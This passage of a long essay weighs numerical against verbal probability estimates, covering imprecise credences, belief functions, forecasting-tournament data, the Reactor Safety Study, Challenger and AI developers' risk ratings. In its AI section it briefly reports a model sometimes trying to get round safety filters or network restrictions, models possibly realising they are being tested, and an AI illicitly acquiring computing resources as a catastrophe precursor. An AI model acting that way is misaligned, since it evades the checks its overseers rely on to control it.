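Betting by the middle of her range would prevent this. She would then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, and Elga asks why her evidence should support so exact a price if it is too vague to support a credence of 45%. He also considers requiring her to narrow her range whenever she acts. In that case, someone who put on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain, though her choice of coat is no evidence about the weather. Another proposal is that refusing Bet A obliges her to accept Bet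 B, either because she planned to or because refusing both is an irrational sequence. Elga replies that Bet B offers her the same money whether or not she has refused Bet A, and money is all she cares about.

Levi had already considered a similar case and accepted the result. He did not think a person had to choose by the same probability on both occasions. Others have tried to avoid the result. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts, 2013) argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise credences are a kind of vagueness.

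The most damaging reply to Elga defends the worst-case rule. Sahlin and Weirich make it in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A person who follows the rule thinks ahead. If she takes A, she will also take B, because together they guarantee $5. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, because B alone could have a negative expected value, and she will end up with nothing. She therefore takes both.

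As Elga points out, the worst-case rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Konek's urn holds ten balls, of which between three and seven are black. Suppose a ticket pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads and a ball drawn at random is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball isn't black. Before the toss, the ticket is worth exactly £5, whatever the urn contains. Once its owner sees how the coin landed, the ticket is worth somewhere between £3 and £7, and under the worst-case rule she would sell it for £4. If she expects a £4 offer, she should pay up to £1 not to see the coin.

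Grilo (2026) endorsed Elga's conclusion in a forum post, and a commenter replied that the bettor really has four options: A alone, B alone, both or neither. Taking both bets leaves her $5 better off than taking neither, whatever happens, so she can rule out "neither" without any opinion about H. The commenter admitted that this is close to the proposal about sequences that Elga rejects, but thought that a rational person who had chosen "B alone" would not change her mind without new information. Keeping to an earlier choice in this way seems sensible for a committee, which can record its plan in the minutes.

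Even if Elga is right, he has not shown that a ranking contains an exact probability. His claim is about perfectly rational people, and he says explicitly that the same evidence may permit several exact credences. Two perfectly rational committee members could therefore agree on the ranking and the evidence for it but give different probabilities for the dam.

### A figure and how easily it would move

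Gregory Lewis recommends keeping the single probability and stating its resilience, meaning how little further evidence or thought would be likely to change it. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan this year at 12%. If she worries about false precision, she might round this to 10% or write "pretty unlikely". Lewis would have her report the 12% and add that she would expect it to move by six percentage points if she spent another five hours on the question.

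Some estimates would change much more. Lewis might start at 50% on whether it is before noon in a town he has never heard of, but a few seconds online would move his estimate close to 0 or 100%.

Lewis thinks that if a decision depends on whether the chance of famine is 10% or 12%, that is a reason to study the question further. If there is no time, he would still use the unrounded estimate, since it should be slightly more accurate on average. He grants that such precision is unnecessary for telling a friend when he will be home.

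A statement of resilience would help the dam committee more than a range, because it could show what an inspection is worth. Suppose the engineer puts the yearly chance of a collapse at 1 in 5,000 and expects an inspection to change it to 1 in 500 if the core is cracked or 1 in 50,000 if it is sound. Her current estimate must be the average of those two figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, which implies about a 1 in 11 chance of finding a crack. The members can then decide whether that chance justifies the cost of an inspection.

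Lewis's method starts from a best guess. It suits the engineer, who has one, but someone with no view on whether the dam's collapse is more likely than winning a 1-in-13,000 lottery draw would have to invent one. Her statement of how resilient that number is would also be a guess.

### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Belief functions separately represent what the evidence doesn't settle. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes using them in debates about AI catastrophe. "P(doom)" is a nickname for a person's probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe.

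Lohn starts with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief, in his technical sense, is the strength of the evidence for a claim. At least one of the six sides has a star, so Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim. At least two sides are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

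He writes such a state of knowledge as a triplet [C, N, I], made up of certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and he calculates probability as

p = C/(C + N).

| State of knowledge | Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-seen die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 1/6 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
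| Expert with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert with almost no evidence | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

Both experts would give 25% as the probability of catastrophe. The first has strong evidence and thinks most of it points to safety. The second has almost no evidence, and what she has is three to one against catastrophe. Lohn shows that even people whose probabilities differ 250-fold could have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. He therefore wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

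Converting a triplet to a probability requires an assumption about the ignorance, and Lohn's formula leaves ignorance out. Giving each hidden side of the die an even chance of having a star would make the probability of rolling a star 5/12 instead of 1/3. Dividing the second expert's ignorance evenly would raise her probability from 25% to almost 50%. When there is no evidence against an event, the formula can also give a probability of 100% despite nearly complete ignorance, as it does for the triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999].

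### Combining the experts

Lohn's triplets become harder to defend when an analyst combines several people's evidence. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The analyst has to decide what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%.

If the experts meant the remaining 0.85 and 0.80 as ignorance, neither has any evidence against a catastrophe. The evidence for a catastrophe fails only if both experts' grounds are worthless, so the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. If they meant certainty that no catastrophe will happen, their agreement is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 on safety, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, whereas Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance.

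| What the experts meant by the remainder | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The same two percentages thus produce a Belief of 32% or 3%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst picked.

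Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, made the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%, while another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors allow, so the rule discards the conflicting combinations and assigns 100% to a tumour, though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule avoids this by assigning 99.99% to ignorance, which is safer but gives the patient almost no information.

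Both rules also assume that the sources are independent. If two experts have read the same articles, combining their assessments may count the same evidence twice. In Lohn's example, Dempster's rule combines two experts' Beliefs of 0.045 and 0.06 into a Belief of 0.078, which is higher than either. If the experts relied on the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging, which gives 0.052.

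Lohn calls the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results "an important shortcoming". He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that they may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. He argues mainly that they communicate uncertainty better. Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, agrees that Belief and Plausibility suit the way people describe evidence.

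### Catastrophes without a canonical probability

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't settle on one figure. The post calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value. The chance of a large asteroid strike is canonical, because astronomers agree on how orbits work and each new observation brings their estimates closer together. According to the post, the chance of an AI catastrophe is not, because people disagree about the mechanism.

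Suppose one framework includes theories that make catastrophe 80% likely and theories that make it 2% likely, and gives the first group nine-tenths of the weight. Its overall probability of catastrophe is 72%. A second framework reverses the weights and arrives at 10%. If both groups predict everything seen so far equally well, Bayes' rule leaves the weights unchanged, and another year without a catastrophe would not change them either. A single observation that was 100 times likelier under the 2% theories would lower the two overall probabilities to about 8% and 2%.

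The post adds that the same news can make frameworks disagree more. If a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws in software, one camp may conclude that capabilities are advancing faster than control, and another that the warning will bring regulation sooner. The post suggests that rival camps agree in advance on an observable step that must come before catastrophe, and on what seeing it would mean. One example is an AI system illicitly acquiring computing resources worth $100 million.

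A commenter objected by imagining aliens whose planet has never suffered an impact. If they saw a moon-sized rock approaching, they could use physics to estimate their chance of extinction without a precedent. The commenter thought that ordinary facts about algorithms, economics and politics likewise contain enough evidence for an ideal reasoner to settle the AI question. The post's author replied that the aliens agree on the mechanism, and that more data can't help if both sides' theories predict it equally well.

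The commenter and the author agree that being unprecedented isn't the problem, and they are right. They disagree about whether the rival theories make the same predictions about the present. The post assumes they do, which is a strong assumption. Its author concedes in the comments that frameworks predict some aspects of the record with different accuracy, and even small differences can add up over many observations if both camps interpret those observations the same way.

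The post also argues that if catastrophe means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history can establish that it has happened, because humanity might recover later. Any workable test must therefore misclassify some futures. This argument doesn't apply to an event with a deadline, such as human extinction by 2100.

Neither argument shows that individuals lack probabilities of their own. A person who has chosen a framework can calculate a probability, but the figure will partly reflect that choice.

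### What the committee's ranking leaves open

If the emergency committee ranked by expected loss, it must think a dam collapse is less than one-fiftieth as probable as a chemical leak. Suppose the members put the yearly chance of a leak between 0.5% and 2%. Any yearly chance of collapse below 1 in 10,000 then fits their ranking, wherever in that range the chance of a leak lies. A chance of collapse between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,500 fits only if the chance of a leak is high enough within the range. To be consistent, the members' comparisons must agree with at least one probability function, but they can agree with more than one.

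A consultant who reads the minutes and writes "1 in 20,000" beside the dam is therefore adding information. The ranking is equally consistent with 1 in 20 million, so she needs other grounds for her figure, such as an inspection report or an assumption about the parts of the dam that nobody has examined.

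## Whether stating numbers improves judgement or only adds authority

A consultant's estimate of "1 in 20,000" will help the dam committee if it is better than a guess, but may do harm if the members trust it more than they should. Nobody can check a single estimate like this against a single dam, but researchers can check thousands of forecasts about events that soon happen or don't, and can compare how people use probabilities stated in words and in figures.

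### Rounding off 888,328 forecasts

Between 2011 and 2015 the Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence. The volunteers estimated, as percentages, the chances of events such as North Korea detonating a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues used the records to test Lowenthal's suspicion that there is no real difference between a 6-in-10 and a 7-in-10 chance. Their data cover 1,832 people, 380 yes-or-no questions and 888,328 forecasts.

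The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. They then moved every forecast to the midpoint of a category, as if the forecaster had chosen a word and the reader had taken it to mean the middle of its range. With three equal categories, 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. The loss in accuracy from rounding is the percentage by which the Brier score gets worse.

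They tried four sets of categories. One has two categories, for reports that state only what "we judge" to be true, and another has three, for low, moderate and high confidence. The other two have seven categories each, one with categories of equal width and one following Directive 203. The table gives the average loss of accuracy for different groups, including the "superforecasters", the project's name for the top 2% of performers each year.

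| Forecasters | Score before rounding | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 48.6% | 17.8% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% | 6.1% |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The figures for superforecasters are so large partly because their original errors were so small. A 2% forecast for something that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to 25%, the midpoint of the lower of two categories, raises the error to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. The superforecasters' median losses were lower, at 142% with two categories, 55% with three and 1.7% with Directive 203.

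These results are strong evidence against a three-way rating such as "low, medium, high", but much weaker evidence against a well-defined set of seven expressions, which made the whole group's score less than 1% worse (a change of about 0.001 on a score of 0.153). Friedman and colleagues reply that governments make so many of these judgements that small improvements add up. Their method also assumes that readers take each word to mean exactly the middle of its official range. Real readers often don't, so using words probably loses more accuracy in practice than in this calculation.

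The researchers checked whether easy questions were producing the result. They excluded 109,240 near-certain forecasts made within two weeks of a question's closing date, divided the rest into three equal groups by how far ahead they looked, and found generally consistent losses in each. They also calculated, for each question, the fewest categories they could use without a statistically detectable typical loss. The average was 6.1, and 42% of the questions needed more than seven. A question's region or topic hardly helped to predict the number.

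The number of categories that estimates supported varied more between forecasters than between questions. The average superforecaster's estimates supported 11.3. An hour's training in probability added about 0.6 of a category, and working in a team added about half of one. Education, numeracy and style of thinking made no detectable difference after Friedman and colleagues controlled for forecasting skill, so being bad at mathematics doesn't excuse Kent's "poets" from stating numbers.

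At the ends of the scale, however, rounding sometimes helped ordinary forecasters. When they gave chances below 15% or above 85%, rounding into seven equal categories made their scores 3.4% worse on average but slightly better at the median. Under a logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes much more severely, rounding improved their scores by 1.1% on average and 7.5% at the median. The researchers first had to change forecasts of 0% and 100%, about a fifth of the total, to 1% and 99%, because a wrong forecast of either kind receives an infinite penalty. Superforecasters' median scores still got worse under both rules. Most people in the tournament therefore seem to have been overconfident when they called something very unlikely, which is the judgement that matters most for rare disasters.

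### Events below 1% and decades away

Almost nothing in the tournament resembles a dam collapse. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and the researchers considered no scale finer than whole percentages. On that scale, yearly chances of 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000 both round to zero.

A forecaster can have an excellent Brier score and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the rare dangers that dominate a safety budget, because the score barely penalises such errors. If the true annual chance of a collapse is 1 in 500 and the engineer says 1 in 5,000, her expected score worsens by only about 0.000003, the square of the gap between the two probabilities. Yet the committee would put the dam's expected loss at £400,000 a year when it should be £4 million.

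More questions would help only if there were a great many of them. If all 380 had concerned events this rare and none had happened, the record would have favoured 1 in 5,000 over 1 in 500 by only two to one, which is not much more help than the dam's fifty years without a collapse. Forecasts about events decades away, including human extinction caused by AI, also can't be scored until those decades have passed.

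The tournament shows that practised people can make finer distinctions than critics thought possible about events in the next few months, for probabilities in the middle of the scale. It offers no evidence either way on whether precision is useful for small probabilities. Extending the finding to yearly chances of 1 in 5,000 requires a separate argument, such as one based on a count of similar dams or a model of how they fail.

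The tournament also doesn't show how people use numbers, because no one had to act on the forecasts. Every participant gave percentages, so there was no comparison with people who gave their forecasts in words.

### Reading numbers and producing them

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser ran such comparisons for *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Their participants were 407 national security officials at two military colleges, most of them officers around the rank of colonel, and 3,017 people recruited online.

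Some participants read about fictional operations: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Half saw the probabilities in words and half as equivalent percentages. In one version of the rescue, the hostages were "likely" or 65% likely to be in a certain compound, and if they were there, special forces were "very likely" or 80% likely to bring them out alive. Participants rated on seven-point scales how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

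Friedman and colleagues found no scenario in which numbers consistently increased support for acting, and several in which they reduced it. If numbers created an illusion of rigor, people who saw percentages should have been keener to act and less willing to wait.

| Participants | Operation | Change in support for acting when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| Online | All | −0.45 |
| Online | Rescue, middling odds | −0.98 |
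| Officials, main group (208 people) | All | −0.10, not significant |
| Officials, main group | Rescue, middling odds | −0.92 |
| Officials, second group (199 people) | Rescue, middling odds | −0.81 |

The second group of officials was also more willing to wait when given numbers. Their average support for delay was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The effect appeared in all three groups for the rescue with middling odds, but across all the operations it was close to zero for the officials in the main group. The evidence that numbers make professionals more cautious therefore comes mostly from that one rescue scenario.

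That story may have been a special case. A reader who sees 65% and 80% can multiply them and find that the rescue has only a 52% chance of succeeding, whereas "likely" and "very likely" sound more promising and can't be multiplied. This explanation is a guess, since Friedman and colleagues didn't establish why support fell. They say it could reflect more careful thought about risk or merely a dislike of basing decisions on numbers. They also point out that caution isn't always right, because acting on incomplete information is sometimes the best decision.

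Both versions of the rescue story included a warning that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, which critics fear people will forget when they see a number. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a percentage with such a warning doesn't push people into rash action, but weaker evidence about the effect of a bare "1 in 20,000" in the minutes of a meeting.

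The results were less favourable to numbers when participants had to produce the probabilities themselves. The researchers asked five questions about the future and 30 about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some people answered in percentages and others chose from seven expressions. Those who gave percentages had Brier scores that were 14% worse among the officials and 11% worse online.

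Overconfidence explained why people using numbers scored worse. Officials who gave percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for officials who used words. Among online participants, the distances were 29 and 22 points. Once the researchers adjusted for the extra harm that certainty did to the scores of people using numbers, those people no longer did worse overall.

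The size of the gap depends on which numbers the words are taken to mean. The researchers converted both kinds of answer to the same seven values for each question, so people who gave percentages got no credit for finer distinctions. Translating the words in other ways shrank the gap to as little as 6% for officials and 4% for online participants. Some people may also have avoided "remote" and "almost certain" because they sounded too strong, which would have improved their scores without any better judgement.

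The worst performers accounted for most of the gap. Without the bottom quarter, it fell to 5% among officials and 3% online, and in the better half of each sample there was no significant difference. Friedman and colleagues suspect that training or more effort would largely remove the bias. They didn't test this, but it is plausible given the effect of an hour's training in the tournament.

The two studies tested people under different conditions, which may explain why one found that percentages contain useful detail and the other that people do worse when they give them. The tournament's volunteers answered many questions, could revise their forecasts and in many cases had been trained, whereas the officials and online participants answered a single survey. Even in the tournament, ordinary forecasters went wrong at the extremes. A risk committee that asks its members for percentages once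 a year, and never finds out how good the last ones were, works under conditions closer to the survey's.

Ido Erev, Gary Bornstein and Thomas Wallsten reported in *The Negative Effect of Probability Assessments on Decision Quality* (1993) that asking people to assess probabilities before they chose could make their choices worse. Because this finding concerns decisions and not just the accuracy of the estimates, it bears more directly on the claim that stating numbers improves decisions. It suggests that requiring everyone to supply a number may do harm even when nobody else sees it.

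### Precision as a sign of knowledge

A number may also affect how much people trust whoever gave it. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested this in 2014. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers who read other people's answers to geography questions thought the person who wrote "20.85 miles" was more confident than the one who wrote "21 miles". InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that 163 participants in a game based on *The Price Is Right* saw price suggestions such as $60 or $63, then chose whose advice they wanted in later rounds, and preferred the people who had given more exact prices.

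It can be reasonable to trust a more precise number. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people who use more significant figures tend to be both more accurate and more confident, and that their precision indicates their confidence beyond what they state. But precision is informative in this way because people were free to choose how exact to be. If a form requires a percentage from every member of a committee, the engineer who has inspected the dam and the member who hasn't will both give one, and a reader can no longer tell them apart by their precision.

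Numbers can also make readers more confident. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* reports an experiment in which people read statements about how many scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Those who saw a figure gave estimates of the agreement about 13 percentage points higher than those who saw a statement in words, and were about 20 points more confident in their estimates. The extra confidence was an advantage here because surveys and literature reviews had measured the agreement. A guessed figure might make readers just as confident without good reason.

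More digits don't always make an estimate more credible, however. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* reports that adding decimal places made people believe an estimate less and made the risk seem smaller. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a "congruence principle", under which an estimate should be only as precise as its subject allows, and a speaker who makes an exact prediction about something incalculable loses credibility. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people who score well on a test of reflective thinking tend to take high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seems predictable. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) call the literature mixed on whether people follow advice more or less when it comes with a confidence interval.

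Overconfident advisers lose their advantage when people can see how accurate they have been. People seldom can when the advice is about rare disasters. An engineer who wrongly gives a dam a 1-in-50,000 yearly chance of collapse will probably finish her career without the error damaging her reputation.

Defenders of words often overlook that vagueness can mislead too. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) paired 500 senders, who knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box, with 500 receivers, who had to guess it from the sender's message. Senders could give a percentage or complete a sentence with a word such as "probable". Only 14% preferred words when they were paid for helping the receiver guess accurately, but the share rose by 25 percentage points when they were paid for pushing the guess up or down.

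Someone who knows the chance is 57% may be unwilling to claim 66%, because that would be a lie, but she can say "probable" to create the same impression and still deny having lied. Most senders who used numbers stayed close to the truth even when they had a reason to exaggerate, while those who preferred words slanted them considerably more. Receivers didn't correct enough for this, even when they knew what the sender was paid for.

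Thaler and colleagues found much the same when academic researchers described the results of a study to government policymakers. When the researchers had an incentive to make the effect look large, they were 29 percentage points more likely to choose words, and the policymakers' estimates of the effect were 22% higher. In another version of the ball experiment, senders could choose between an exact percentage and a ten-point range such as "between 55 and 65 percent". An incentive to persuade made them 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range, so the usual remedy for false precision also gives people room to mislead when they have a reason to.

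The senders in the experiment all knew the true answer, whereas nobody assessing a dam does. But the experiment does counter the suggestion that using words is more modest than using numbers. A company that wants to release a product and calls its dangers "low" has the same incentive as those senders, and its readers probably won't discount the word enough.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first attempt to calculate the overall risk of accidents at American nuclear power stations. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work. His team started with a fault such as a burst pipe, traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed, and multiplied the probabilities along each path. They estimated that a given reactor's core had about a 1-in-20,000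 chance of melting each year.

The executive summary gave more prominence to an average person's yearly chance of being killed by an accident at any of 100 reactors. It put this at 1 in 5 billion and compared it with the chances of dying in a car crash or by lightning. This figure and the 1-in-20,000 chance of a meltdown could both be correct, because the study estimated that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. But if each of 100 reactors has a 1-in-20,000 chance of a meltdown every year, the yearly chance of a meltdown somewhere is about 1 in 200, which a reader who saw only "1 in 5 billion" would have been unlikely to guess. The comparison also counted only deaths soon after an accident, though the full study estimated later deaths from cancer.

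The Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the group praised the method as an advance, but said it could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It also said that the executive summary described the report poorly and that people had misused the summary in public debate. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable.

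A ten-digit figure gave the public an impression of safety that the calculation couldn't support, and the regulator took more than three years to disown it. Critics of numerical risk estimates can cite this as a strong example of false precision.

Yet the calculation had also identified risks that engineering judgement had missed. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study concluded that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed much of the risk. Lewis's group complained that the Commission's research and rules didn't reflect this. On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the Commission's statement, a routine disturbance at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a leak through a valve that stuck open. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of cooling water, and about half of the core melted.

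The study was thus most useful for comparing causes and least reliable in its estimate of the total risk. This partly supports people who prefer rankings, but the study's ranking came from multiplying hundreds of numerical estimates. A panel that had rated each fault "unlikely" could not have found that several minor faults together mattered more than the burst pipe everyone was worried about.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

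The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its seven crew in January 1986. In an appendix to its report, he recorded estimates of the chance that a flight would lose the shuttle and its crew. The estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by NASA managers. Feynman observed that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

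Feynman found little basis for the lower estimate. A safety official at the launch range had found that about 1 in 25 earlier rockets had failed, and thought special care might reduce this to roughly 1 in 100. NASA replied that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was necessarily very close to 1. Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The managers appear to have treated a goal as an estimate.

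Stating that goal as a figure gave it unwarranted authority. But the numbers also exposed a thousandfold disagreement inside one organisation. If everyone had written "very unlikely", engineers and managers could have signed the same document without noticing that they disagreed, as members of the Board of National Estimates did over Yugoslavia. Exposing the disagreement was useful only if someone then asked why it existed, as Feynman did after the accident.

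The flight record could not have settled the matter earlier, just as the dam's record cannot. Even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, there was a 79% chance that all 24 flights before Challenger's last one would return safely, as they did. One loss in the first 25 flights was about 790 times more likely at that risk than at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles by the time the programme ended in 2011. The chance of losing at least two was 39% on the engineers' figure and about one in a million on the managers'. The managers' estimate was precise enough to be refuted by the flight record, but that took two accidents in which fourteen people died.

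## What AI companies' risk ratings and thresholds imply

Companies that build the most advanced AI models mostly rate the dangers of those models in words, and these ratings are harder to refute than the NASA managers' figure. If a company calls the risk of a disaster "very low" and the disaster happens, the company can still say that very unlikely events sometimes happen.

### Anthropic's "very low"

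Anthropic publishes a "system card" with each of its new Claude models, describing its tests of what the model can do and how it might cause harm. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic rates the model's "alignment risk" as very low. This is the risk that an AI system will do serious harm by acting against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has in mind a system that people rely on heavily, with wide access to sensitive assets and the ability to act on its own and hide what it is doing. Such a system might do something that would "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe".

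The card covers three other dangers as well.

| Danger | What would count | Anthropic's finding for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Hard to be sure, so Anthropic assumes it can; with safeguards, the risk is "low but still not negligible" |
| New chemical or biological weapons | The model can stand in for the few experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier | Threshold not crossed |
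| Automated research | The model can replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams | Threshold not crossed |

Anthropic's summary of these findings gives no probability for any of them, though the card reports many other numbers. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a virology test on which human experts averaged 0.221. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored during internal use, the model tried to get round a safety filter or network restriction, or to reach a service illegitimately. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task. Estimating the chance of catastrophe from this frequency of misbehaviour would require many further estimates, starting with how often such an attempt could do lasting damage.

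A risk can be low because the harm would be small or because it is unlikely. Anthropic's "very low" rating is for a global catastrophe, so the company must think it unlikely. This supports the claim that ratings contain judgements of probability, but an outsider can't work out the number from the rating. American intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for 5–20%, while the lowest band in the UK's National Risk Register is below 0.2%, and the card's summary doesn't use either scale.

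It is also unclear what event a number would describe. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model takes a harmful action of the kind Anthropic describes, and that the action would raise the chance of a later catastrophe by ten percentage points. The model would then add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Both "1%" and "0.1%" would be fair answers to how big the alignment risk is. Kennedy would have had the same problem interpreting "30%".

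### One label for a rising risk

Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already judged to be very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies, so Anthropic gave it the same rating. An ordinal scale works well here without numbers, because if the first rating is right and the second model is no more dangerous, the second rating is right too.

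The method works less well when the risk goes up. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) describes the alignment risk as very low "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reports a similar verdict on that model, "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Anthropic had rated the "sabotage risk", a closely related danger, of one of those earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6, as "very low but not negligible".

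Readers therefore know that the risk has risen and the label hasn't changed, but not whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold. If it had doubled with each of five releases, it would be 32 times as high, and the company could still call it "very low" because the term has no stated upper limit. A company that had defined "very low" as below 1 in 10,000 would have to change the label or the definition once the risk passed that limit, and people would notice.

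*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a wider version of this problem. Many AI developers assess "marginal risk", the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. When the baseline keeps moving, each increase can look small while the total risk across the industry grows.

A rating based on comparison with another model is also only as reliable as that comparison. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, but Anthropic considers Mythos 5 stronger in this field, partly because of a test in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one run and none in another, where it went silent for the last eight hours. thezvi wasn't persuaded, arguing that a sensible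 user would have noticed the silence and stepped in. Three runs are also a small sample, as Anthropic partly concedes when it says it has not run these experiments at scale.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, makes a more general complaint about the "very low" risk rating that Anthropic gave an earlier model. It argues that the rating depends on behavioural tests that may not measure what they are meant to, on a model that may realise it is being tested, and on other AI models acting as judges. The post claims that in places "the card's reassurance outruns the evidence", not that the model is unsafe. Critics of numerical estimates usually make this complaint about percentages, but here it applies to a verbal rating.

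### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels, High and Critical, which call for different safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that OpenAI defines severe harm fairly concretely, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but they could not tell what probability of such harm the company would accept. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is numerical, but it measures the speed of progress. To reach it, a generation's worth of progress would have to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace would have to last for several months.

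Suppose a company with levels like these announces that it cannot rule out that a new model has reached the highest one in cybersecurity. That statement would be true whether the company thought the chance was 2% or 80%. It also refers only to the model's ability, and someone would still have to use that ability to cause harm.

Vague wording of this kind can be enough for a decision. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards would waste $10 million, and that leaving them off a model that needed them would lead to an expected loss of $1 billion. The safeguards are then worth having if the chance that the model needs them is above about 1%. The company can act as soon as it has a serious doubt, like a doctor who treats a suspected blood clot when its probability is 11%. It doesn't need to work out whether the chance is 5% or 50%, because the safeguards are worth having either way. Anthropic's decision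 to treat Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons, while admitting that it was hard to be sure, follows the same logic.

### What a capability threshold takes for granted

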